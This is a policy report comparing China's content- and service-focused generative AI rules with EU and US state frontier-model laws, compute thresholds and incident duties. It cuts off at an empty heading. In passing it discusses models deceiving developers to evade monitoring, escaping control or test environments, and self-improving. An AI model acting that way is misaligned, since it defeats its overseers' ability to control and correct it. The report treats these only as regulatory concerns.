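# Social Stability and Catastrophic Risk as Rival Bases for AI Regulation in China and the West

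## The two bodies of rules and the terms they use

Governments began writing binding rules for generative artificial intelligence in the early 2020s, in response to different concerns. China's rules deal mainly with services open to the public and the risk that they will produce material the authorities regard as a threat to political and social order. The laws that the European Union, California and New York have passed for the most capable models deal mainly with the risk that a model could help someone kill large numbers of people or could escape human control.

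This report calls the two views the stability frame and the extinction frame. In the stability frame, AI is dangerous chiefly because its public output can disturb political and social order. In the extinction frame, AI is dangerous chiefly because very capable systems could kill people on a vast scale or escape human control, although most of the laws based on this view use the milder words "catastrophic" or "systemic" risk. Both bodies of rules also address other concerns. Chinese rules on generative AI cover privacy, discrimination and intellectual property, and the EU's AI Act applies to far more than the most capable models.

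### Models, services and weights

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a request. It stores what it has learned in its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers. A large model has many billions of them. Developers train a model by running it on a vast number of examples and adjusting the weights a little at a time to improve its predictions. A text model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes by repeatedly adding its prediction to the text and predicting again. Further training, often on answers that people have written or rated, teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. An agent is a model that a developer has given tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and allowed to use them repeatedly in pursuit of a goal, so that it can carry out tasks as well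 as answer questions.

A service is what a company builds around a model so that other people can use it, such as a chat app or a programming interface that lets other firms' software send requests. Unlike the model alone, a service has user accounts, logs, filters that check questions and answers, and an operator who can switch it off. A chatbot may therefore decline a question because its developer trained the model to decline, or because a filter in the service blocked the question before it reached the model.

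The weights are a large file. If the developer keeps the file private, everyone else must use the model through a service that the developer controls or licenses. If the developer publishes it, the model has open weights, and anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its R1 model. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, used a third-party provider, OpenRouter, to ask a version of R1 in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The reply still named no programmes and praised the Chinese government's work for ethnic cultures. A model can evidently keep habits from its training when it runs outside its developer's app, without that app's filters.

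In its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, identifies weaknesses in both open and closed models. Users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy at once. Only the vendor designs a closed model's safeguards, and outsiders find them hard to audit.

The Chinese rules focus on AI services, while the Western rules focus on AI models. Article 22 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023) defines a provider as an organisation or person that uses generative AI technology to offer a service, including through a programming interface. The EU's AI Act places its most relevant duties on providers of a "general-purpose AI model", meaning one general enough to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently.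 California and New York regulate developers of a "frontier model", a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability, which they identify by the amount of computation used in training.

### The Chinese instruments

China has no single AI law. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, put AI legislation on its work plans for both 2025 and 2026, but the government has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a survey for lawyers. The existing rules come in layers. General statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information form the top layer. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law brought AI into that layer on 1 January 2026, though it sets out no detailed duties for companies. Administrative measures sit below the statutes, and each covers a particular technology and binds the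 companies within its scope. Technical standards add detail, with those prefixed GB mandatory and those prefixed GB/T recommended.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads on nearly all of China's AI regulation. Its first dedicated rules on algorithms, the Algorithm Recommendation Provisions, came into force in 2022. They are binding, and they originally covered software that decides what people see in a news or video feed. They matter for generative AI because they set up a filing system. A company must register its algorithm with the CAC and undergo a security assessment if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capability", which roughly means that it could sway or organise the public.

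The Interim Measures followed in 2023, about eight months after the release of ChatGPT. The CAC issued them with six other national bodies, including the ministries for industry, education and the police, and they took effect on 15 August. They are binding and, despite the word "interim", remain the central Chinese instrument on generative AI. They apply to services that generate content for the public in mainland China, so they do not cover an institute that develops a model without offering it to the domestic public. Article 17 requires providers whose services could sway or mobilise the public to file under the 2022 system. In practice, filing works as permission to launch. Authorities punish violations under existing statutes. Where those have no suitable provision, they can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

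The standard GB/T 45654-2025 covers how a company shows that its service is fit for filing. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration issued it in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. TC260 proposed and manages it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published the English translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard sets requirements for training data, the model's answers and the surrounding service. One principal aim is content security, which means keeping illegal or politically harmful material out of both the data and the output.

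The letters GB/T mark the standard as a recommendation, but it carries more weight than that label suggests. Its introduction lists support for filing as one of its purposes, and Legal 500 notes that regulators widely consult recommended standards when they judge whether a company has complied with binding rules. A company that ignored this one would be taking a considerable risk with its launch. Still, the CAC may not hold every company to every provision. CSET questions how enforceable the stricter provisions are while Chinese developers compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. Several firms subject to the standard also helped to draft it, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

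The AI Safety Governance Framework has less legal force than any of these. TC260 published it in 2024 and revised it in September 2025 and September 2026. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. The framework classifies risks, including loss of human control over AI, and recommends responses, but it is not binding. English-language coverage can obscure this. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) says "the Chinese government issued" the latest version. That wording fairly reflects the framework's backing, since the CAC guided the work, but it could lead a foreign reader to mistake a committee's guidance for law.

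The CAC has primary responsibility for enforcement. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator act within their own fields, for example against AI-enabled fraud or misleading advertising. In April 2026 the CAC began a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI applications. Its targets included services that had skipped filing, providers with weak security review, and AI content without the labels that separate 2025 measures require.

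### The Western instruments

The EU's AI Act is a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. Most of its text deals with matters other than frontier models, such as prohibited uses of AI and systems in high-risk settings. This comparison covers only its rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable of these models. Providers have had to comply with those rules since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

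Because the Act states these duties broadly, a Code of Practice spells out what a developer can do to meet them. *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* (Sun, 2026) reports that the Code appeared on 10 July 2025 after nearly 1,000 participants helped draft it. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have accepted its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, so it must satisfy the AI Office by other adequate means. The Code resembles the Chinese standard in one respect, which is that both are formally optional but give companies the most obvious way to satisfy a binding rule.

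California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American state law on frontier models to take effect. It requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier safety framework, a document that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The state Attorney General enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

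New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, largely copies California's law but requires more detail in the framework and faster incident reporting. The act is binding and takes effect on 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for large developers to register. As of December 2026, companies are still preparing for it. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), a new unit under the Attorney General will enforce the law, while an office in the Department of Financial Services, known as DIGIT, handles registration and oversees incident reporting. Illinois has passed a similar statute, SB 315, which also starts to apply on 1 January 2027 and will later require annual independent audits.

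### What "the West" leaves out

Grouping these laws under one heading is convenient but somewhat misleading. Sun repeats legal scholar Anu Bradford's well-known classification, in which the EU's approach to technology rests on rights, the American approach on markets and the Chinese approach on the state. Sun also cites Wenlong Li's warning that such categories hide disagreements within each system and the gap between written rules and enforcement. The EU and the American states are closest on frontier models, but even there they differ over which risks to cover. The EU's Code requires developers to assess harmful manipulation along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, while SB 53 has no category for harmful manipulation.

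The United States has no federal frontier AI statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious proposals from members of Congress as of 4 December 2026, none of them law. The federal government has instead relied on agreements with companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments on safety practices. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A voluntary federal framework for testing frontier models existed by August, but the White House had still not released it in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*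 (CBS News, 2026).

Federal policy has at times opposed the state laws. An executive order of December 2025 told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating model development. Congress has so far been unwilling to override the states. The Senate had earlier voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill, and Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. For now, the binding American rules on catastrophic risk come from individual states, and a future Congress could displace them.

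### The word *anquan*

Chinese documents on AI use one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security." English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection from accidents and unintended harm, and "security" for protection from attackers, so anyone translating a Chinese title that contains *anquan* has to choose how to render it.

English versions of these documents use "safety" and "security" inconsistently. GB/T 45654-2025 has "security" in its own English title. CSET chose "safety" for its translation because it judged the text to be mostly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems and less about deliberate abuse or sabotage. TC260 uses "Safety" in the English title of its Governance Framework, but the American law firm Haynes Boone uses "Security" in the title of its summary of the first version, *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*.

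CSET's reasoning is sensible, but neither "safety" nor "security" really fits political content. A chatbot that gives an unwelcome answer about Taiwan has not malfunctioned in an engineering sense, and nobody has attacked it, but Chinese regulators still treat the answer as a matter of *anquan*. In presenting a draft companion standard on labelling training data, CSET points out that the standard's idea of safety and security includes protecting people physically, preventing disinformation and censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

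Analysts disagreed about what *anquan* meant in a pledge from December 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, signed commitments on AI *anquan*, which the English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, read the pledge as evidence of "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers on safeguards against catastrophic risk. The China Media Project objected that the signatories had primarily promised political security, because ten of the seventeen had contributed to the standards on generative AI then about to take effect, which listed violations of "core socialist values" first among the risks.

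The objection is a good reason not to infer agreement from the English wording, but it does not show that the companies meant only censorship. A firm can help write a content standard and also worry about losing control of its models. Translation can also mislead in the other direction. A reader who sees *anquan* translated only as "security" may think Chinese policy papers are about hackers and dissent, but TC260 uses the word in its 2026 framework for the risk that AI escapes human control. Because the word fits either frame, a reader has to look at the harms a Chinese document lists and what it requires companies to do about them to tell which frame it follows.

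## How a view of the danger becomes a legal duty

China's Interim Measures and California's SB 53 each list harms, but the lists have little in common. Comparing them is the quickest way to see what their drafters feared.

### The harms in the legal texts

Article 4 of the Interim Measures puts the stability frame into law. It requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. It bans content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the country's image, encourages separatism or undermines national unity and social stability. The same clause bans the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, along with false and harmful information. An official can find every one of these harms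 by reading a text or looking at a picture, and the ban applies whether or not anyone acted on the content.

California and New York built their laws around "catastrophic risk". Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, set the two statutes side by side, and Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* shows that they define the term identically. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment, will materially contribute to death or serious injury for upwards of 50 people, or to at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

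- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime if a human did it, with no meaningful human intervention;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Both laws exclude lawful activity by the federal government, harm the model did not materially contribute to, and risks from information that is already public in a similar form elsewhere. Article 4 has no exception for public information, so a provider cannot excuse a subversive answer by showing that a foreign newspaper printed the same thing.

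The statute's definition of "catastrophic risk" combines the casualty threshold with the three kinds of model behaviour, so a model that slips out of its developer's control meets it only if the escape could also contribute to casualties or damage on the required scale. *California’s SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, wrongly presents the threshold and the three behaviours as four alternatives. The duty to report incidents is broader. As Gluck explains, a developer must report a model that deceives it to evade controls or monitoring if the deception shows a materially increased risk, even when nobody is hurt.

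SB 53 and RAISE share the extinction frame's account of how harm would arise, through weapons, autonomous action and loss of control, but they apply it to much smaller events. Their threshold of fifty people is about one in 160 million of the world's population, and a sufficiently expensive incident qualifies with no deaths at all. Enforcement also depends on society surviving. In California, a developer has 15 days to report most incidents, and the Attorney General can then sue over violations. These arrangements suit a disaster on the scale of a plane crash or a large industrial accident.

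The EU's definition is looser and sets no minimum number of deaths. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and can spread at scale. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition covers weapons and loss of control, but also large-scale manipulation of the public, which would also concern a Chinese content regulator.

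### From harm to evidence to duty

A simple argument links these definitions to the rest of each regime:

1. Lawmakers' view of the danger determines which harm they write into the law.
2. The harm determines what evidence a regulator needs.
3. The evidence determines whom the regulator watches, and when.

A regulator concerned about forbidden answers can ask the chatbot questions and read its replies. It should watch the company running the service, from launch until the service closes. But a regulator concerned about a biological attack can't wait to observe one. It needs to know what the model is capable of, so it should watch the developer from the moment the model exists.

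The link from danger to harm is strong in China, where Article 4 reads almost as a description of political instability. In the American states, it holds for the list of causes but not for the death thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine regulatory schemes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that earlier bills used a threshold of 100 deaths and that California's legislature cut it to 50 in the final text of SB 53. Lawmakers had to set a threshold somewhere, and no theory of AI risk yields either figure.

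Which evidence is relevant depends on the harm, but legislatures do not always require that evidence. Someone worried about bioweapons should want to know whether a model can help make one. Yet Gluck points out that neither SB 53 nor RAISE prescribes any particular test. Each large developer describes its own thresholds and how it assesses them, so the regulator may still lack the relevant evidence.

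The link from evidence to timing is the weakest of the three. A dangerous model is dangerous inside the laboratory, before any customer uses it. Both state laws partly account for this by requiring large developers to address catastrophic risk from internal use, and California's also requires them to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments every three months. But developers do not have to publish a model's transparency report until they deploy the model. If lawmakers had followed this logic strictly, the main duties would begin before training. China's timing fits its focus on social stability better, because an unreleased model cannot sway the public.

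### A law written from extinction

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, does follow the logic strictly. Its sponsors started from the survival of humanity and built the rest of the bill from there. The bill is not law, and ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported that it faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress.

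*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or can easily be modified to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and execute "the disempowerment of humanity". The definition has no casualty threshold or dollar figure. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

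The bill also covers systems well short of superintelligence. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying, even internally, systems with any of six "precursor" characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that others include systems deceiving humans, modifying their own functions and giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Advanced development would stop until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to file plans with the department before development and get its approval before public release.

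All three links are present here. No court could remedy the harm afterwards, so the duties have to rest on evidence of what the system can do rather than evidence of injury. They apply to everyone who might build, hold or pay for the system, and they begin before it exists.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. The sponsors say today's models can automate research and hack into computers, and the bill lists both traits. This is a serious objection to the drafting, particularly since Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he welcomed the prospect of medical breakthroughs. But the breadth is hard to avoid, because a legislator who wants to stop a system before it becomes uncontrollable must ban something that comes earlier, and in 2026 the candidates are abilities that the leading models already have to some degree.

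Not every legislator who fears extinction proposes a ban. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill whose text appears on congress.wiki, cites "existential threats to humanity" but would set up a federal testing programme. The programme would help Congress find out whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or escape human control, and would draw up options for oversight, including nationalisation. The two bills address the same danger but differ on how much proof should come before drastic action.

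### SB 1047 and what replaced it

California is the best-documented case of the same view of the danger leading to different legal duties. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. Both target mass-casualty harm from the most capable models. SB 1047 covered mass casualties from weapons, other incidents with mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and other grave harm to public safety. In November 2026 Newsom's administration published recommendations for a third version of the rules, but these are not yet law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations.

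| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) | Recommendations (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No requirement | Verified shutdown protocols; state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
| Before release | Safety protocol, cybersecurity and shutdown capability in place before training | Framework and transparency report published by deployment | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
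| Outside checks | Annual independent audit | Developer discloses whether it used outside evaluators | Mandatory independent oversight |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Wider reporting duties |

The penalties shrank as well. Under SB 1047, a first violation could have cost a developer up to 10% of what it spent on computation for the model, and a later violation up to 30%. For a model at the bill's $100 million cost threshold, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

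The change from SB 1047 to SB 53 is the reverse of what one would expect if lawmakers derived duties from harms. CSIS found that SB 53 was the first of the American bills in its comparison to list loss of control as a risk, so the earlier SB 1047 did not list it. Yet SB 1047 required a shutdown capability, and SB 53 does not.

Industry lobbying is the obvious explanation. CSIS reports significant industry pushback against SB 1047, and critics called its shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Legislators removed a requirement for outside evaluation from New York's RAISE Act after fierce opposition. The act's maximum penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million.

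Newsom gave a different reason for the veto. He objected that SB 1047 applied strict standards according to a model's size without properly considering whether companies were deploying it in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). He also warned in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. But SB 53 kept the size threshold and reserved its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These provisions do little to address Newsom's stated objection but do address the companies' complaints about cost, which makes the lobbying explanation more convincing. However, Newsom also commissioned an expert report that favoured transparency, and SB 53 drew on it.

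CSIS, whose analysis runs to June 2026, concluded that the "kill switch" had lost support. But by September, amid alarm over AI models that had broken out of test environments, Newsom had ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described this as "reviving parts of a bill" vetoed two years earlier. The November recommendations would go beyond SB 1047 in one respect, by letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

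Companies and trade associations do not always agree on regulation. Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September. OpenAI supported both, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because the laws might fragment standards.

California's account of the danger changed much less between 2024 and 2026 than the legal duties it set out for AI companies. Perceptions of how near the danger was did change, as did politicians' views of what they could impose on the companies. The fear of extinction explains why California legislators consider shutdown powers and capability tests at all, but it is a poor predictor of which ones they will adopt in a given year.

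### Habit and constitutional limits

Lobbying can explain why SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047, but not why California legislated about weapons and China about subversion. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a discussion among specialists, offers the simpler explanation that China and the United States both kept to the way they already regulated the internet. China extended a large body of rules for controlling information, and Washington left most matters to markets, lawsuits and existing agencies.

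The Chinese half of this argument is persuasive. The China Media Project says the CAC sits directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, the pseudonymous Bit Wise shows that the CAC carried the filing clause over from its 2022 algorithm rules almost unchanged. The agency applied a test it already had, rather than studying chatbots and concluding that public opinion was the main thing at stake.

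Habit explains the CAC's choice of frame, but the perceived size of the threat seems to explain why it was stricter with generative AI. The 2022 rules let a company file up to ten working days after launch. In 2024, Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that officials were testing the models behind public generative AI services before launch, sometimes over several rounds. The CAC imposed this much heavier duty under nearly the same wording, which Bit Wise takes as a sign that the authorities see a greater threat in generative AI.

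The American half of the argument is less convincing for the states. California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI statutes, which the country would not have if it had kept to its habits.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents American governments from banning or compelling most lawful speech because of its viewpoint, so a Californian version of Article 4 would almost certainly fail in court. In October 2024, a federal judge in *Kohls v. Bonta* blocked most of a narrower California law, which targeted deceptive AI-generated election material. State legislators who want to regulate AI models therefore have a good reason to focus on harms such as weapons and cyberattacks, where the objection to a model's output has nothing to do with opinion.

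Free-speech law explains what American legislators avoided better than what they chose. They could have built their frontier laws around privacy or jobs without touching political speech. The EU, which has no First Amendment, covers harmful manipulation in its Code of Practice, as one would expect if free-speech law had narrowed the American list. But the Code also shares the American concern with weapons and loss of control, so that concern cannot depend on American constitutional law. CSIS attributes much of the overlap to the same few companies, and many of the same researchers and civil society groups, working on both the European and the American texts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for instance, publicly supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code.

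### Whether the labels are fair

The labels "stability" and "extinction" omit much of what Chinese and Californian policy covers. China's Interim Measures also address privacy and discrimination, and Article 10 requires providers to guard against minors' over-reliance on or addiction to generative AI. The 31 content risks that Chinese companies must test for include ordinary consumer harms, and Chinese policy documents discuss loss of control. California has separate laws on companion chatbots, deepfakes, fraud and AI in the workplace.

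Chinese courts have also dealt with harms unrelated to chatbot output. Another contributor to the ChinaFile discussion describes a Hangzhou case in which a company decided that AI could do much of a quality-control supervisor's job. It offered the man a lower-paid position and dismissed him when he refused. The court found the dismissal illegal and ordered compensation. The contributor connects such rulings to the Party's interest in social stability, which is reasonable. But if protecting jobs, children and privacy all count as "stability", the term would cover every Chinese rule and explain nothing. The term is more useful if it covers only the political and social effects of what AI systems tell the public, which would exclude the Hangzhou ruling.

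Used that narrowly, the labels fit the provisions that select companies for special scrutiny. A Chinese service that discriminates against users breaks the rules, but it has to file only if it can sway or mobilise the public. A company can likewise breach California's privacy or child-safety laws without being covered by SB 53.

The EU fits the "catastrophic risk" label worst, because its rules for the most capable models cover both catastrophe and rights. The "serious incidents" that providers must report include violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment. A developer in Europe may therefore have to report an incident even if nobody lost control of the model and nobody was physically hurt.

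## What brings an AI system under the rules: public launch or training compute

China's rules apply to an AI system when it is launched as a public service, while the Western laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Neither test requires evidence that the system is dangerous. A Chinese company can therefore train the country's most powerful model without coming under the Interim Measures, as long as it does not offer the model to the public. A developer in California comes under SB 53 once it begins a large enough training run, even if nobody outside the company ever uses the model.

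### Launching a service in China

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The exemption does not depend on the model's size, cost or ability. The rules therefore cover a two-person firm that puts a poetry generator on its website, but not an insurer whose staff use a very large model to summarise claims.

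Every service covered by the rules must obey the content bans, but only those with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capability" must also file. Chinese regulators defined that phrase in 2018, in rules on security assessments for internet services. It covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short video, live streaming, and any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people to take specific action.

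A chatbot fits this definition awkwardly, since its users talk to a program and not to one another. But it can reach as many people as a popular blog, and the catch-all is vague enough to cover it. This vagueness favours the regulator because, without a numerical threshold, a company cannot prove that the rules don't apply to it, so a cautious company has good reason to file. The 2018 rules set no minimum number of users either, though they require a new assessment if a sharp rise in users greatly changes a service's power to sway or mobilise people.

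### Counting operations in the West

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR, describes a successful argument as a waiver. The threshold mainly determines who has to make the case, because the Commission can also designate a model below it based on factors such as benchmark results and number of users.

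California and New York set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and made it part of the definition of a frontier model. California's SB 53 covers any developer that has trained or begun training such a model. A developer above the threshold cannot argue for an exemption, and officials cannot apply the law to a model below it, even if the model concerns them.

Both states reserve their heavier duties for "large" developers, whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. This threshold has little to do with danger. A new laboratory could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a model with well over 10^26 operations before it had sold anything. California would require it to report serious incidents, but not to publish a frontier safety framework until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. The threshold seems intended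 to identify companies that can afford compliance staff, and revenue is a reasonable guide to that.

### Estimating a model's training compute

Outsiders can estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

C = 6ND

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or a piece of one. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, so each parameter takes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. The formula covers only the main training run and omits some of that run's computation, chiefly the calculations that relate the tokens of a long text to one another.

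DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is a convenient example because DeepSeek published the necessary figures in its technical report. The model has 671 billion parameters but is a "mixture of experts", divided into many parts, and it sends each token through only a few of them. It uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

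V3's training compute is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give about 6 × 10^25 operations and wrongly place V3 far above the EU threshold.

V3 is now two years old, and its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks among the ten best models in the world, according to Rong's article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). The total number of parameters is not enough to calculate C, but it allows a rough illustration. If V4-Pro used the same share of its parameters per token as V3, about 5.5%, N would be 88 billion. The model would then cross the EU's line after some 19 trillion tokens and the American line after some 190 trillion, nearly 13 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. With a smaller share, it would need more tokens to cross either line. On these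 assumptions, V4-Pro could fall on either side of the EU's line but is very unlikely to have reached 10^26, so a model ranked among the world's ten best may not be a "frontier model" in California.

### Hard cases

SB 53 applies in full when a company keeps its best model to itself and uses it to write software and run experiments. A large developer must still send the state quarterly summaries. The EU's AI Act is weaker here. As Kodama and Chen note, its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, also leave out a provider's own model if it is used for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. This gap is strange in a law concerned with loss of control, because a model can escape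 from a laboratory as well as from a customer, and some models broke out of test environments in 2026.

China's exemption for internal use fits the stability frame much better, though not perfectly. A company could have an unreleased model write a million political posts and publish them through ordinary social media accounts. The public would read the output without having access to the model. China's general rules on online content would cover the posts, but the Interim Measures probably would not require anyone to file or assess the model, because the company offers no generative service.

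Distillation is harder for the Western laws to handle. A developer distils a model by training a smaller one on its answers, which can pass on much of the larger model's skill at a small fraction of the cost. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported training a model with 7 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its R1 model. The small model solved 55.5% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

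Training a student model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens generated by a teacher model with 200 billion active parameters takes about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the EU's threshold. The AI Act's recitals also count the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Generating a token takes only two forward operations per active parameter, so the teacher's output adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the total is still less than a tenth of the threshold. SB 53 counts the original training run when a developer fine-tunes an existing model, but it does not count a large model's training run when a developer trains a separate small model on the large model's answers.

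The Chinese trigger avoids this difficulty, because a distilled model needs the same filing as its teacher model if the company puts it in a public chatbot. The filing requirement does not depend on a model's capabilities, so it also does not single out a small model that is unusually good at virology.

A weak chatbot with ten million users produces the opposite result. Its operator must file in China, but California's SB 53 does not apply, however many users the chatbot gains. The European Commission could in principle designate the underlying model, since it may take a model's reach into account, but it would need to show an impact comparable to that of the most capable models. Both triggers work here as their drafters would have wanted, because a chatbot of this kind can mislead a great many people but cannot help anyone build a weapon.

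The last difficulty is that developers now improve models in ways the formula does not capture. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Both the AI Act and SB 53 count the compute this uses. It takes about eight operations per parameter for each token the model writes and then learns from, two for writing and six for learning. A trillion such tokens would have added only 9% to V3's total. If reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning by much more than 9%, the compute figure will understate the change.

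Compute used to answer questions does not count toward a model's training compute. If a developer lets a finished model reason for 100,000 tokens about a question instead of 1,000, each answer takes at least a hundred times as much computation and may be much better, but the training compute stays the same. The same is true of running many copies of the model on one problem. A regulator that looks only at training compute, or only at whether the service is open to the public, will miss these gains.

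### Why lawmakers count operations anyway

These cases support Newsom's complaint, in his veto of SB 1047, that smaller models might be just as dangerous as large ones. A fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate over time. As training methods improve, developers get more capability from each operation, so models below the threshold become more dangerous. As chips get cheaper, companies far behind the frontier begin to exceed the threshold.

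Still, a better trigger than training compute is hard to find. Developers have to plan their compute before training begins, so they know in advance whether the law will apply. A test of dangerous abilities needs a trained model, and someone has to decide which models to test. Compute is also hard to dispute, at least for the company that holds the records, and a compute threshold exempts the many firms whose models are far too small to be worrying. These advantages justify using compute to choose which models deserve a closer look, but they don't justify treating every model below the threshold as safe. The EU's design is better than California's on this point because the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold.

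The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without new legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### China's proposed export thresholds

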